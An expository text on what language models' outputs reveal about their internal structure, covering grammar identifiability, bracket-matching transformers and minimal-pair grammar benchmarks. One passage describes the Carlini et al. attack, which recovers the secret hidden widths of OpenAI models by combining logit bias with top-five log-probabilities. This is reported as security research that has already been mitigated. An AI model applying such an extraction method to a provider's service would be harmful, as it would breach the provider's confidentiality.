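Myhill and Nerode's theorem assumes that the investigator knows the verdict on every string, which no real experiment can provide. In a 1956 paper of thought experiments on sealed machines, Edward Moore proved that after any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further test. In the divisibility example, such a machine could have enough extra states to count the first thousand digits, follow the usual rule for numerals up to that length, and accept everything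 longer. Tests on numerals of up to a thousand digits would not distinguish it from the original.

An upper limit on the number of states removes this possibility. If two machines have at most six states each and accept different sets of strings, they disagree on some string of at most ten symbols. Testing all 2,047 binary strings of that length or shorter would therefore establish which set of strings a six-state machine accepts. A network with finite memory that reads a limited amount of text also has a finite number of states, but so many that the corresponding test would be impossible.

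Moore also described a machine in which, for any two states, some experiment can tell them apart, yet no experiment can determine which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, since an input that answers one question about the starting state can make another unanswerable. Language models don't pose this problem, because an investigator can restart one from the same state as often as necessary.

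### Why nested phrases are harder

Identifying a finite-state machine reveals little about how words group into phrases. Clark (2013) points out in *Learning Trees from Strings* that such a machine gives each string only one structure, which always branches to the right, as in Grammar 1. Context-free grammars allow other groupings, but no comparable theorem holds for them in general.

One obstacle is that infinitely many structurally different context-free grammars generate any given context-free language, as Clark notes. A list of ungrammatical strings wouldn't help to choose among them, because they all exclude the same strings. Preferring the smallest grammar doesn't help either. Grammar 1 and Grammar 2 tie for smallest, because each has two rules and no grammar with a single rule could generate infinitely many strings.

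Another obstacle is that no procedure can decide, for every pair of context-free grammars, whether they generate the same strings. For two deterministic finite-state machines, one can check whether they accept the same strings by reducing both to their smallest forms and comparing these. One can still settle the question for particular pairs of grammars, as the arithmetic did for the two toy grammars, but no general method can reduce all grammars that generate the same strings to a common form.

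The two toy grammars cannot be told apart even with the probabilities that a language model supplies along with its strings. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012), in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees*, investigated how widespread this problem is. They asked whether exact sentence probabilities are enough to recover the rule probabilities of probabilistic context-free grammars, which attach a probability to each rule. They treated grammars that differ only in the names of their categories as the same, and excluded a negligible set of special cases, such as grammars in which every category produces the same words equally often.

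Their test looks for a way to change the rule probabilities slightly without changing anything observable. The formula F = (α + β)/r², from the discussion of Piantadosi's physicist, has such a flaw, because the force depends only on the sum. To detect flaws of this kind, one can compute a table called the Jacobian. It has a row for each observable quantity and a column for each parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the observable changes with the parameter. If the physicist measures the force at distances 1 and 2, the table is:

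| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| Force at r = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Force at r = 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The lower row is a quarter of the upper one, so it adds no constraint. The rank, which is the number of independent rows, is therefore 1, and fixing two parameters requires a rank of 2. If the rank equals the number of parameters, every small change in the parameters affects at least one observable.

Hsu and colleagues compute the rank at randomly chosen parameter values. They prove that, with probability 1, this one check gives the right answer for almost all other values, as long as the observables are polynomials in the parameters. Sentence probabilities meet this condition because they are sums of products of rule probabilities. Computing the rank is also more reliable than just comparing the number of observable quantities with the number of parameters. For two-word sentences, one restricted grammar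 had more observable quantities than parameters but still failed the check, because some of the quantities were redundant.

They ran the test on several kinds of model with vocabularies of two to eight words:

| Model | How it builds a sentence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General probabilistic grammar | A category splits into any pair of categories, with a probability for each pair | Failed for sentences of 3, 4 and 5 words, even given the probability of every sentence |
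| Restricted grammars | A category splits in two, and the left and right parts are chosen independently | Passed for sentences of 3 or more words |
| Dependency models | Words attach directly to other words, without categories | Passed for sentences of 3 or more words |
| Hidden Markov models | A chain of hidden categories produces one word each | Passed for sentences of 3 or more words |

Hsu and colleagues believe that the general grammar's rule probabilities cannot be recovered from its sentence probabilities at any sentence length. This is a more serious failure than in the toy example, which involved only a single pair of grammars. Almost any choice of rule probabilities has infinitely many alternatives, arbitrarily close to it, that give each sentence of the tested length the same probability as the original does.

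The result has three limits. Their general grammar picks the shape of each tree at random, with all shapes equally likely, whereas in an ordinary probabilistic grammar the category of a phrase influences whether it splits further. They also tested each sentence length separately, and combining lengths could add constraints. Finally, the sentences fail to determine the probabilities of the rules, but two different settings of those probabilities might still favour the same tree for a given sentence.

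The grammars that passed are not realistic for English because they choose the two parts of a phrase independently. A verb phrase can consist of a verb and a noun phrase, as in "saw birds", or of an adverb and a smaller verb phrase, as in "often slept". Choosing the parts independently would sometimes combine the adverb with the noun phrase and produce "often birds". Passing the test also guarantees only that the sentences contain enough information to identify the grammar. Identifying it requires solving a system of polynomial equations, which can be extremely slow in general, and Hsu and colleagues gave efficient methods for only some of the models that passed.

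These results mostly suggest that a language model's outputs don't determine its internal structure. Even if someone knew that a network computed its probabilities with a grammar of the general kind, a range of rule probabilities would fit its exact output probabilities. Nobody knows in advance that a trained transformer uses a probabilistic grammar at all.

### A class of languages whose strings determine the trees

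Clark proved that for some languages, a learner can infer a grammar and its trees from grammatical strings alone. The proof relies on substitutability, a property that formalizes the idea that constituents of the same type can replace one another.

The context of a string is whatever comes before and after it. In "the tall man", the context of "tall" is "the" before it and "man" after it. A language is substitutable if any two non-empty strings that share one context share all their contexts. In such a language, a string that can replace another in one sentence can replace it in every sentence.

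The language aⁿcbⁿ has this property. It consists of some number of a's, then a single c, then the same number of b's: "c", "acb", "aacbb" and so on. The c marks the middle, so any part of a string that contains it shows how many more a's or b's the rest must supply. Clark's algorithm can learn this language from just "c" and "acb", as follows:

1. Both strings can stand alone as complete sentences, so they share a context. By substitutability they are interchangeable everywhere.
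2. Replacing the "c" inside "acb" with "acb" gives "aacbb". Repeating the replacement gives the rest of the language.
3. The learner sorts fragments of strings into classes whose members are interchangeable. For instance, "ac" and "aacb" belong together, since both need one more b.
4. It discards every class that is just a sequence of other classes. Every member of the class containing "ac" is an a followed by a complete sentence, so this class is unnecessary. Three classes remain: the letter a, the letter b, and the complete sentences, which we can call C.
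5. It uses the remaining classes as the grammar's categories and looks for the simplest rules that connect them. These are C → a C b and C → c. It rejects C → a a C b b, because applying C → a C b twice gives the same result with more structure.

The resulting tree for "aacbb" is properly nested:

```
    C
  / | \
 a  C  b
  / | \
 a  C  b
    |
    c
```

The theorem covers substitutable languages that contain at least one string but not the empty string, and that leave finitely many classes after step 4. It assumes that every string of the language eventually appears in the learner's input. After some finite amount of input, the learner settles permanently on a grammar identical to the target except for the names of its categories. The algorithm's running time grows only polynomially with the amount of input.

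Without the c, the language is no longer substitutable. In aⁿbⁿ, which contains "ab", "aabb" and so on, the strings "a" and "aab" can both come before a final "b", giving "ab" and "aabb". In a substitutable language, sharing this one context would mean they shared every context. But "a" can also come before "abb", giving "aabb", while "aab" cannot, because "aababb" is not in the language. A learner that relied on substitutability would wrongly treat "a" and "aab" as interchangeable and accept "aababb".

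Clark acknowledges that natural languages are not substitutable either. English allows "the man is tall", "the man is here" and "the tall man", but not "the here man".

Even within the class, the "correct" trees are those of one particular grammar, which Clark defines from the language itself, much as Myhill and Nerode's theorem identifies the smallest machine. For example, the strings of a's from the two toy grammars form a substitutable language, because "a", "aa" and every longer string occur in all the same contexts. The construction gives them the rules C → C C and C → a, which allow every way of grouping the a's in pairs and match neither Grammar 1 nor Grammar 2. If a device were using Grammar 1, the learner would reproduce its strings perfectly but assign them extra trees.

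Clark's own test on formulas of logic gave a similar result. From eight formulas with words in place of the symbols, the algorithm learned the whole language and gave each formula a single tree, which differed from the textbook one. Because "(not A)" and "(A or A)" are both formulas, "not" and "A or" share a context, and the algorithm put them in the same category. It therefore grouped "A or" together in "(A or B)" before adding "B". Clark notes that these trees still work for interpreting the formulas. The strings do not show which of the two structures a person or a machine uses.

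Later work extended the approach to probabilistic grammars. *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs* (Clark and Fijalkow, 2020) replaced substitutability with other conditions, the most important of which is anchoring. A grammar is anchored if each category has at least one word that belongs to no other category. That word appears in exactly the same contexts as the whole category, so the category can be detected from the strings. The other conditions limit the grammar's ambiguity and require it to contain every rule that would not add new strings.

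Clark and Fijalkow's grammars split a phrase into exactly two parts, a requirement that *Beyond Chomsky normal form* (Clark, 2021) relaxes. The paper proves that two grammars in the larger class that generate the same strings are identical up to renaming, and that if they also give those strings the same probabilities, their rule probabilities match too. The result avoids the problem that Hsu and colleagues found because its conditions exclude most of the grammars that cause it. When asked whether English satisfies these conditions, Clark replied that one of them, anchoring, is probably too strong for natural language in general, because some categories have no one-word members.

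### Transformers that match brackets

The results so far concern grammars and simple machines, but Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved a theorem about transformers in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. They used strings of nested brackets, in which "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. To know which closing bracket may come next, a system has to identify the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The textbook method is to keep a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its closing bracket appears.

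A transformer uses attention to move information between positions. At each position, an attention layer assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, then computes a weighted average of vectors derived from them. Researchers often plot these weights to see which earlier tokens a prediction draws on. If a network imitated a stack, one might expect most of the weight to fall on the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had trained networks that showed patterns like this.

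Wen and colleagues considered transformers with two layers. They assumed that the first layer's output for each bracket depends only on its type and its depth of nesting, and that every bracket makes some contribution to the second layer's result. They then asked what must be true of the second layer if the network predicts as well as possible on strings of every length. Their answer is the balance condition. An attention layer computes its weights from scores, and the condition is that

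score of an opening bracket − score of its partner

must stay the same whichever closing bracket the network has just read. In an optimal network, the contributions of the two brackets to the second layer's result then cancel.

For the network to be right at every length, the contributions of the two brackets in a matched pair must cancel exactly, because a matched pair has no effect on what may come next. If an unmatched "[" were followed by a thousand copies of "()", and each "()" left even a small amount in the sum, together they would swamp the contribution of the "[". The network's prediction would then be almost the same as if the unmatched bracket had been of another type.

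Wen and colleagues also proved a converse, that a network satisfying the balance condition can predict optimally if it has suitable first-layer outputs and a large enough feed-forward network after the attention step. The condition restricts only the difference between the two scores in a pair, so the weight on the pair as a whole can vary a great deal from one position to the next.

The attention weights can even be uniform. For example, the network could keep a separate counter for each type of bracket at each depth. An opening bracket adds 1 to its counter, and the matching closing bracket subtracts 1. After "[()", the counter for "[" is at 1 and the counter for "(" is back at 0. Uniform attention averages over all positions, which divides every counter by the same number, and a later normalization step removes that scaling. The rest of the network then only needs to find the deepest nonzero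 counter. A plot of the attention weights would not show the nesting, even though the network would predict the brackets perfectly.

The theorem shows that optimal outputs do not determine the attention pattern. They do reveal something about nesting, because a network that always permits the right closing bracket must somehow compute which opening bracket is unmatched. But if depth is limited, this computation does not require a general procedure for nesting. With two types of bracket and at most four levels, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible lists of unmatched brackets, so a finite-state machine with one state for each list, plus one for errors, could make the same predictions.

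Wen and colleagues then trained small transformers to see whether ordinary training favours the stack-like solution. The training strings had two types of bracket, at most four levels of nesting and fewer than 28 symbols. All the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on new strings of this kind, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. The patterns also varied with the random starting weights. On one test string, the patterns of two networks differed by an average of 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received information about word position. Random patterns would have differed by 2.85. Fixing the first layer's output in a particular form made the networks more alike, reducing the average difference to 0.24.

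These networks were not perfect predictors, however, and the theorem applies exactly only to perfect ones. Their accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols was far from optimal, but it improved when training included a penalty that encouraged matched pairs to cancel. Testing on long strings can therefore reveal some internal differences that testing on short strings misses, in this case how nearly the pairs cancel. Networks that are correct at every length can still differ in their attention in ways that no string would reveal.

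### Reading a network's width from its logits

Outputs reveal at least one structural fact about real language models, which is their width, the number of entries in the hidden state. A model computes its logits by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix. Because the width is usually much smaller than the vocabulary, the logit vectors for all inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

Take a model with five tokens and a width of 2. For each token, the matrix has two numbers that determine how the logit depends on the hidden vector (x, y). Suppose that the five logits are:

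x, y, x + y, x − y, 2x + y

Three prompts that produce different hidden vectors might then give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits of the five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, −1, 1 |
| C | (3, 2) | 3, 2, 5, 1, 8 |

An investigator who sees only the logits can notice that the row for C is three times the row for A plus twice the row for B. Any other prompt's five logits will also be a combination of the rows for A and B, with different multipliers. The table therefore has rank 2, the width of the model, however many prompts the investigator adds. If the width were 3, a third prompt could produce a row that was not a combination of the other two.

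This limit is known as the softmax bottleneck. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) states that, for any collection of inputs, the rank of the table of logits is at most the width. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows that the rank of the table of log-probabilities can be one more than the width, because converting logits to log-probabilities shifts every entry in a row by the same amount. It also points out that the bottleneck does not restrict which token can be the most probable, so text from a model that always picks its most probable token may contain no sign of the width.

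In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used the rank to measure the width of real models. They proved that the rank never exceeds the width, and that the two are equal if the prompts produce hidden vectors that vary in every possible direction and the final matrix preserves all of those directions. In practice, rounding errors make every row look slightly independent of the others. The researchers therefore looked for a sudden drop in the size of the independent components, which separates real variation from rounding error.

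On six models whose design was public, the method gave these results:

| Model | Designed width | Width measured from logits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 |

The exception was GPT-2 Small, which Carlini and colleagues found uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions. As with the machine that tracked remainders on division by six, the outputs reveal the structure that affects behaviour, which can be smaller than the full structure.

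They also tested five OpenAI models whose widths were secret. OpenAI's service did not provide logits, but it reported the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bonus to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers boosted four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with a fixed reference token, which let them reconstruct all the logits, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The method gave widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, at a cost of one or two dollars each. OpenAI confirmed that all five results were correct. The researchers agreed not to publish the results for two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive.

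For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered the final matrix, though not exactly. In the toy model, doubling both numbers in every hidden vector and halving every number in the matrix would leave all the logits the same. Many other combined changes to the vectors and the matrix would also cancel out, so the logits determine the matrix only up to such changes.

The measurement also relies on knowing the model's general design. Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider could add extra dimensions to the final layer and fill them with faint random noise. When they did this to GPT-2 Small, it appeared to be 1,024 dimensions wide, with almost no effect on its predictions.

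They also saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, where the computation is not a simple matrix multiplication. Other researchers have recovered entire networks from their outputs, but only small ones of a simpler type, whose inputs an attacker can vary continuously. Knowing the width does not help much with the question about phrases. The width is how many numbers the model uses to summarize a text before predicting the next token, and a model of any width might use those numbers to represent nested constituents or facts about word order.

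The width concerns predictions of one token at a time. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended the idea to longer continuations, with a theorem that resembles Myhill and Nerode's. Their theorem uses a table with a row for each possible beginning of a text and columns for the logits after each possible continuation. Myhill and Nerode's theorem counts the different rows in a similar table of verdicts, while theirs uses the table's rank. It concerns a simple machine whose state is a list of d numbers. Each new token selects a matrix that multiplies the state, and another matrix converts the state into logits. They prove that such a machine can reproduce a language model's probabilities exactly if and only if the table's rank is at most d for every way of dividing the text into beginning and continuation.

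Complete outputs would therefore determine the size of the smallest machine of this type. The tables for the language models that Golowich and colleagues measured had only approximately low rank, so a small machine could imitate those models closely but not exactly. Even an exact match would not show that a transformer works like this machine, which has no attention and updates its state only by multiplication.

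## Grammar benchmarks and string probabilities

The most common test of a language model's grammar uses only its outputs. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to two nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, which linguists call a minimal pair.

### Scoring one pair

The table shows how a model might score "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and the same sentence with "is" instead of "are". The numbers are invented, and c is the probability of the opening words, which both sentences share.

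| Part of the sentence | With "are" | With "is" |
|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | c | c |
| The verb | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| on the table, plus the end marker | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Whole sentence (the product) | 0.00012c | 0.00009c |

Since c appears in both products, it doesn't affect the comparison. The model passes because the sentence with "are" is more probable, and it would also pass with a much narrower margin. A model's accuracy on a benchmark is the percentage of pairs it passes, and guessing would give 50%. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) also reports the average difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, which measures how strong the preference is. In this example, the difference is about 0.29.

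A model might assign a high probability to "are" merely because the word is common in similar texts. Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2021), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, avoid this problem by keeping the verb the same and changing the nouns. They compare the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" with its probability after "The key to the cabinets". This test is hard for a model that relies on neighbouring words, because "cabinets are" is much more common than "cabinet are". A model would fail if it made the verb agree with the nearest noun, but it would pass if it either made the verb agree with the first noun or used nested phrases.

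### Scores since 2016

Tal Linzen and two colleagues introduced the method in 2016. They took sentences from Wikipedia and changed the verb from singular to plural or the reverse. According to Jumelet and colleagues, networks at the time struggled when the verb was far from its subject or when other nouns came between them.

*BLiMP* (2019), by Alex Warstadt and colleagues, extended the method to 67 tests of 1,000 pairs each, covering a dozen areas of English grammar. A program produced the pairs by filling templates with words. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four, passed 61.2% of the pairs. An LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, passed 69.8%, and OpenAI's transformer GPT-2 passed 81.5%. Individual people chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, and a majority vote of twenty people picked it 96.4% of the time.

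Large language models now make few errors on English agreement. Jumelet and colleagues built 128,321 sentence pairs that test agreement in 101 languages, and the large models they tested scored between 98.6% and 99.5% on the English pairs before any chatbot training. The best average across all the languages was 90.2%, and most of the shortfall came from languages with little text online. Small models trained on a single language beat every large multilingual model on 14 of the languages. Further training to turn a model into a chatbot lowered accuracy by about three points. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes the benchmark as fairly simple and contrasts it with a Japanese one on which some scores were as low as 17%, far enough below 50% to show that a model consistently prefers the wrong sentence.

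In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested a rarer phenomenon. Words such as "anymore" and "ever" usually need a negative word or a question, so "She does not drink milk anymore" is grammatical in standard English and "She drinks milk anymore" is not. On 12,866 sentence pairs in 33 languages, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters averaged 97.9%, while a 5-gram model averaged 63.2%. Every multilingual model they tested exceeded 98% on English. The method requires the probability of every word in a chosen sentence, so these scores come from downloadable models, which are not the strongest in existence.

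When scores are this high, errors in the answer key start to matter. Native speakers rejected the intended contrast in 9.6% of their judgements on Güven and colleagues' pairs, and in 30% for English. The researchers then corrected or discarded the faulty pairs. Using a language model for such checks would be cheaper, but the title of *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) points to a drawback. The checking model is the same kind of system as the models under test and may share their blind spots.

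### From a score to a structure

A score of 98% does not show that the model represents nested phrases if a system that doesn't represent them could score as well. Researchers can check this by giving the test to a system that certainly doesn't.

Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, re-examined an experiment by Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen. Prasad and colleagues gave LSTMs a little extra training on sentences of one type, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers", and then measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability, on new sentences. Surprisal fell more for sentences of the same type than for sentences with a different structure, which they took as evidence that the networks represented the structures.

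Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with a model that tracks sequences of at most four words. For six of the seven sentence types, its surprisal also fell more for sentences of the same type. They then gave the original LSTMs extra training on sentences with scrambled words, which removed the syntax and left only the vocabulary. The advantage again appeared for six of the seven types. Both effects were smaller than in the original experiment, so the LSTMs may have learned something more. But the original experiment set no minimum effect size for evidence of syntax, and both the four-word model and the LSTMs trained on scrambled sentences would have met its criterion.

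Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, ran a similar check on BLiMP and on Zorro, a comparable benchmark limited to words that young children hear. They compared simple baselines with BabyBERTa, a small transformer that other researchers had trained on about five million words of speech to children.

| System | BLiMP | Zorro |
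|---|---|---|
| BabyBERTa | 60.7% | 78.9% |
| 5-gram model of words, from the same speech | 50.7% | 63.4% |
| 5-gram model of parts of speech, from the same speech | 37.9% | 57.6% |
| Hand-written linear rules | about 84% | 94.0% |

The researchers wrote a rule for each test, and none of the rules refers to constituents. On a Zorro test about gaps inside subordinate clauses, always choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gives a perfect score. On another, choosing the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer" is enough. The rules scored 100% on 14 of Zorro's 23 tests and averaged higher than GPT-2 on BLiMP.

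This comparison favours the rules, because the people who wrote them had seen the pairs and could match each rule to its test, whereas a language model has no information about which test a pair belongs to. A model that favoured "the" as the third-last word of every sentence would also be very bad at predicting ordinary text. So the rules show that most of these pairs can't reveal hierarchical structure, but they don't make it likely that models use such rules. On BLiMP's two agreement tests with a distracting noun, the hand-written rules did little better than guessing. But Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that the correct noun always comes first in these tests, so the rule "agree with the first noun" would be enough to pass them.

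Güven and colleagues recommend that every such benchmark include n-gram baselines, and they separate the pairs that their 5-gram model solved from those it didn't. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the solved pairs and 87.7% on the others. The gap narrowed as models grew, from 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model to 2.8 for the largest, which passed 96.1% of the pairs that the 5-gram model failed. That result rules out the possibility that the largest Gemma model uses only the last few words.

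It doesn't rule out every linear rule. Many of the ungrammatical sentences came from deleting "not" or a similar word, so a rule that looked for a negative word anywhere in the sentence would pass those pairs at any distance. A more revealing pair would contain "not" in both sentences:

- The man who smokes does not drink milk anymore.
- \*The man who does not smoke drinks milk anymore.

In the ungrammatical sentence, "not" belongs to the clause about smoking and cannot support "anymore". A model has to account for the position of "not" here, but a sufficiently specific linear rule could do so.

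### Messages and errors

Even with a well-designed pair, using probability as a sign of grammaticality needs some justification, because the two are different properties. Chomsky's 1957 example, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", was a very improbable string when he wrote it, but it is grammatical. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions under which comparing probabilities is informative.

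They imagine that a writer first chooses a message m and then puts it into words, either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a string s is a sum over all the ways it could have come about:

P(s) = Σₘ Σ_g P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the probability that someone expresses the message m. The variable g records whether they express it correctly or with an error, and P(g | m) is the probability of that outcome given the message. P(s | m, g) is the probability that the result is the string s. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct wording. They also assume that errors are rare and that each additional error makes a string less probable by a roughly constant factor.

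Under these assumptions, the sum gives a grammatical string a probability of approximately P(m). An ungrammatical string one error away has a probability of approximately P(m) multiplied by a small number for the error. Dividing one probability by the other cancels P(m), so the comparison depends only on the error.

Their example uses the eight strings that combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of them are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". People on Earth talk about one moon far more often than about several. Suppose the message about the moon has probability 0.01, the message about several moons has probability 0.00001, and an error multiplies the probability by 0.01:

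| String | Most likely message | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges | The moon | 0.01 |
| \*The moon emerge | The moon, with one error | 0.0001 |
| The moons emerge | Several moons | 0.00001 |

The ungrammatical string "\*The moon emerge" is ten times as probable as the grammatical one about several moons, and GPT-2 ranks the two in the same order. This ranking doesn't show that GPT-2 is insensitive to agreement, because the two strings most likely express different messages. The fair comparison is between "The moon emerges" and "\*The moon emerge".

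Two sentences can therefore differ by only one letter and still not be a good pair. "\*The moon emerge" is one letter away from "The moons emerge", but it is more likely to be a slip for "The moon emerges". The agreement item about the cabinet has a milder version of this problem, since "The keys to the cabinet is" could be a slip for "The key to the cabinet is". Hu and colleagues have to assume that the ungrammatical sentence is not this close to a much more probable message.

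They drew three predictions from this framework and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. They used two models for each language; the English ones were GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rise and fall together, and less closely when their meanings differ more | Generally held in both languages |
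| The difference between the two log-probabilities matches the difference between people's ratings, and less closely when the meanings differ more | The match appeared in both languages, but it weakened with meaning only in English |
| Probability separates unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences poorly | Held in English, the only language they tested for this |

They measured the difference in meaning with another network, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

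The first prediction is a weak test because two sentences that share nearly all their words will have correlated probabilities under almost any model, including a 5-gram one. The link with human ratings is more informative, because a model could easily assign higher probability to the right sentences without the difference being largest where people's ratings differ most. The Chinese result that did not fit came from only 213 pairs, compared with 1,883 in the English collection. Hu and colleagues note that the Chinese pairs covered a narrower range of differences in meaning, that the network measuring those differences may have been worse for Chinese, and that Chinese speakers' ratings may reflect somewhat different factors. The failure could easily be a measurement problem, but for now the evidence for this part of the framework comes from English.

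The framework also affects how to interpret another finding by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues. Using example sentences from linguistics publications, they compared how much scores varied among eight sentences with the same structure but different words. Human ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and the neural models' scores by 0.45 to 0.55. Changing the words changes the message, so string probabilities should vary even in a model with a perfect command of grammar. The models' greater variation is therefore not necessarily a failure to recognise shared structure. Hu and colleagues make the related point that loosely matched pairs can make a model appear less competent than it is.

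The framework thus justifies using well-matched pairs to measure a model's sensitivity to grammar, but not to infer how the model achieves that sensitivity. The equation treats grammaticality as a single yes-or-no variable and has no terms for constituents or the steps of a computation. Grammar 1 and Grammar 2, the toy grammars for strings of a's, would get the same score on any minimal-pair test.

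### The missing threshold

Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther reject the use of sentence pairs altogether. People can judge a single sentence without seeing an ungrammatical counterpart, and they argue that a model's need for one "already counts as an inherent discrepancy from humans". They also say that if probability reflected grammaticality, there should be some threshold that grammatical sentences exceed and ungrammatical ones don't.

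Grammatical sentences cannot all have raw probabilities above a fixed positive threshold. The probabilities of all strings add up to one, so at most a million strings can each have a probability above one in a million. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, so even a model with flawless grammar must give nearly all of them probabilities below this or any other positive threshold.

Adjusting for length or rare words could in principle help separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Hu and colleagues tried five scoring formulas, including the average log-probability per token and one that also subtracts how common each token is. The chance that a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 would mean no separation. The same models passed roughly 80% of the minimal pairs.

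Hu and colleagues rebut the claim that a model lacks grammar if no probability threshold separates grammatical from ungrammatical strings, since their framework predicts poor separation even for a model that is sensitive to grammar. Their reply does not remove the contrast with people, because a speaker can judge whether a string is grammatical, and the string's probability alone does not provide that judgment. The network might still distinguish grammaticality from probability internally, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) looks for that distinction with probes, which read a model's activations instead of its outputs.

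### Fillers and gaps

In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", the object of "devoured" is missing, and "what" stands in for it. Linguists call "what" a filler and the missing position a gap. Each needs the other, but some constructions, called islands, don't normally allow a gap inside them. Wilcox and colleagues found that neural networks had learned the basic relation and most of the island constraints tested. They concluded that children could learn these patterns without inborn knowledge specific to language.

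Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023) dispute this in *Large Language Models and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus*, using sentences in which a second gap makes an otherwise forbidden gap acceptable. One construction is the parasitic gap, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon". No object follows either "talking to" or "annoy". Adding "you" after "annoy" makes the sentence ungrammatical.

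They tested seven models on thousands of sentences built from templates to check whether "soon" was more probable than "you" after "annoy". GPT-3 was correct in 40.9% of the parasitic-gap cases, and no other model exceeded 18.1%. They also tested sentences with gaps in two joined clauses, the construction on which ChatGPT failed Katzir's test in April 2023. GPT-3 scored 71.6% on those, and the next best model scored 30.1%.

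Wilcox and colleagues' method allows for the possibility that "you" is simply a very common word after "annoy". It compares the same choice with and without a filler. The surprisals below are invented, and a lower number means a more expected word:

| Beginning of the sentence | Surprisal of "you" | Surprisal of "soon" | Preference for "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know who John's talking to is going to annoy … | 3 | 7 | −4 |
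| I know that John's talking to Mary is going to annoy … | 2 | 12 | −10 |

This model fails the direct test because it still prefers "you" after the filler. But the filler has raised its preference for "soon" from −10 to −4, so it passes the comparison. When Lan and colleagues scored the models this way, nearly all did better, and the two largest, GPT-3 and GPT-J, did convincingly well.

Lan and colleagues reply that a good learner would not let the frequency of "you" override the grammar. They also estimate that GPT-3's training text equalled about 10,300 years of a child's exposure to language, so the model's success is little evidence of what a child could learn. This is a strong answer about learning, their main concern, but the comparison is a better measure of what a trained network has learned because it isolates the effect of the filler.

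Passing the comparison does not show that a model represents nested structure. A model that assigned a higher probability to missing objects whenever a sentence contained "who" would pass too, without locating the gap in any clause. The scores are also old, since the newest model Lan and colleagues tested was a version of GPT-3. The largest models did best on the comparison, so current models may no longer fail it.

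### Asking the model directly

Another approach is to ask a chatbot whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella, Günther and Leivada did this in 2023 and reported that three models had low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards "yes".

Hu and colleagues object that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests more than grammar. In their example, a model trained on text that never included the word "grammatical" could know as much about sentence structure as any other model and still be unable to answer. Three of them had earlier found, with others, that string probabilities on key constructions agreed well with human judgements. But direct questions do not always underestimate a model. Jumelet and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Song and others in which such questions gave better results than probabilities for larger models. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language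 Models across the World's Languages* (2026) treats knowledge about language as a separate ability, and summarizes another benchmark on which models made human-like acceptability judgements in several languages.

In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) put a series of questions to OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a model that reasons before it answers. In one question, "glart" could mean either a kind of alien or "to please". "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" can therefore mean that aliens that other aliens please also please aliens, with one clause nested inside another. The model wrongly accepted a version with an extra "glarts" at the end. When the researchers asked it for an ungrammatical sentence, it produced a strange but grammatical one.

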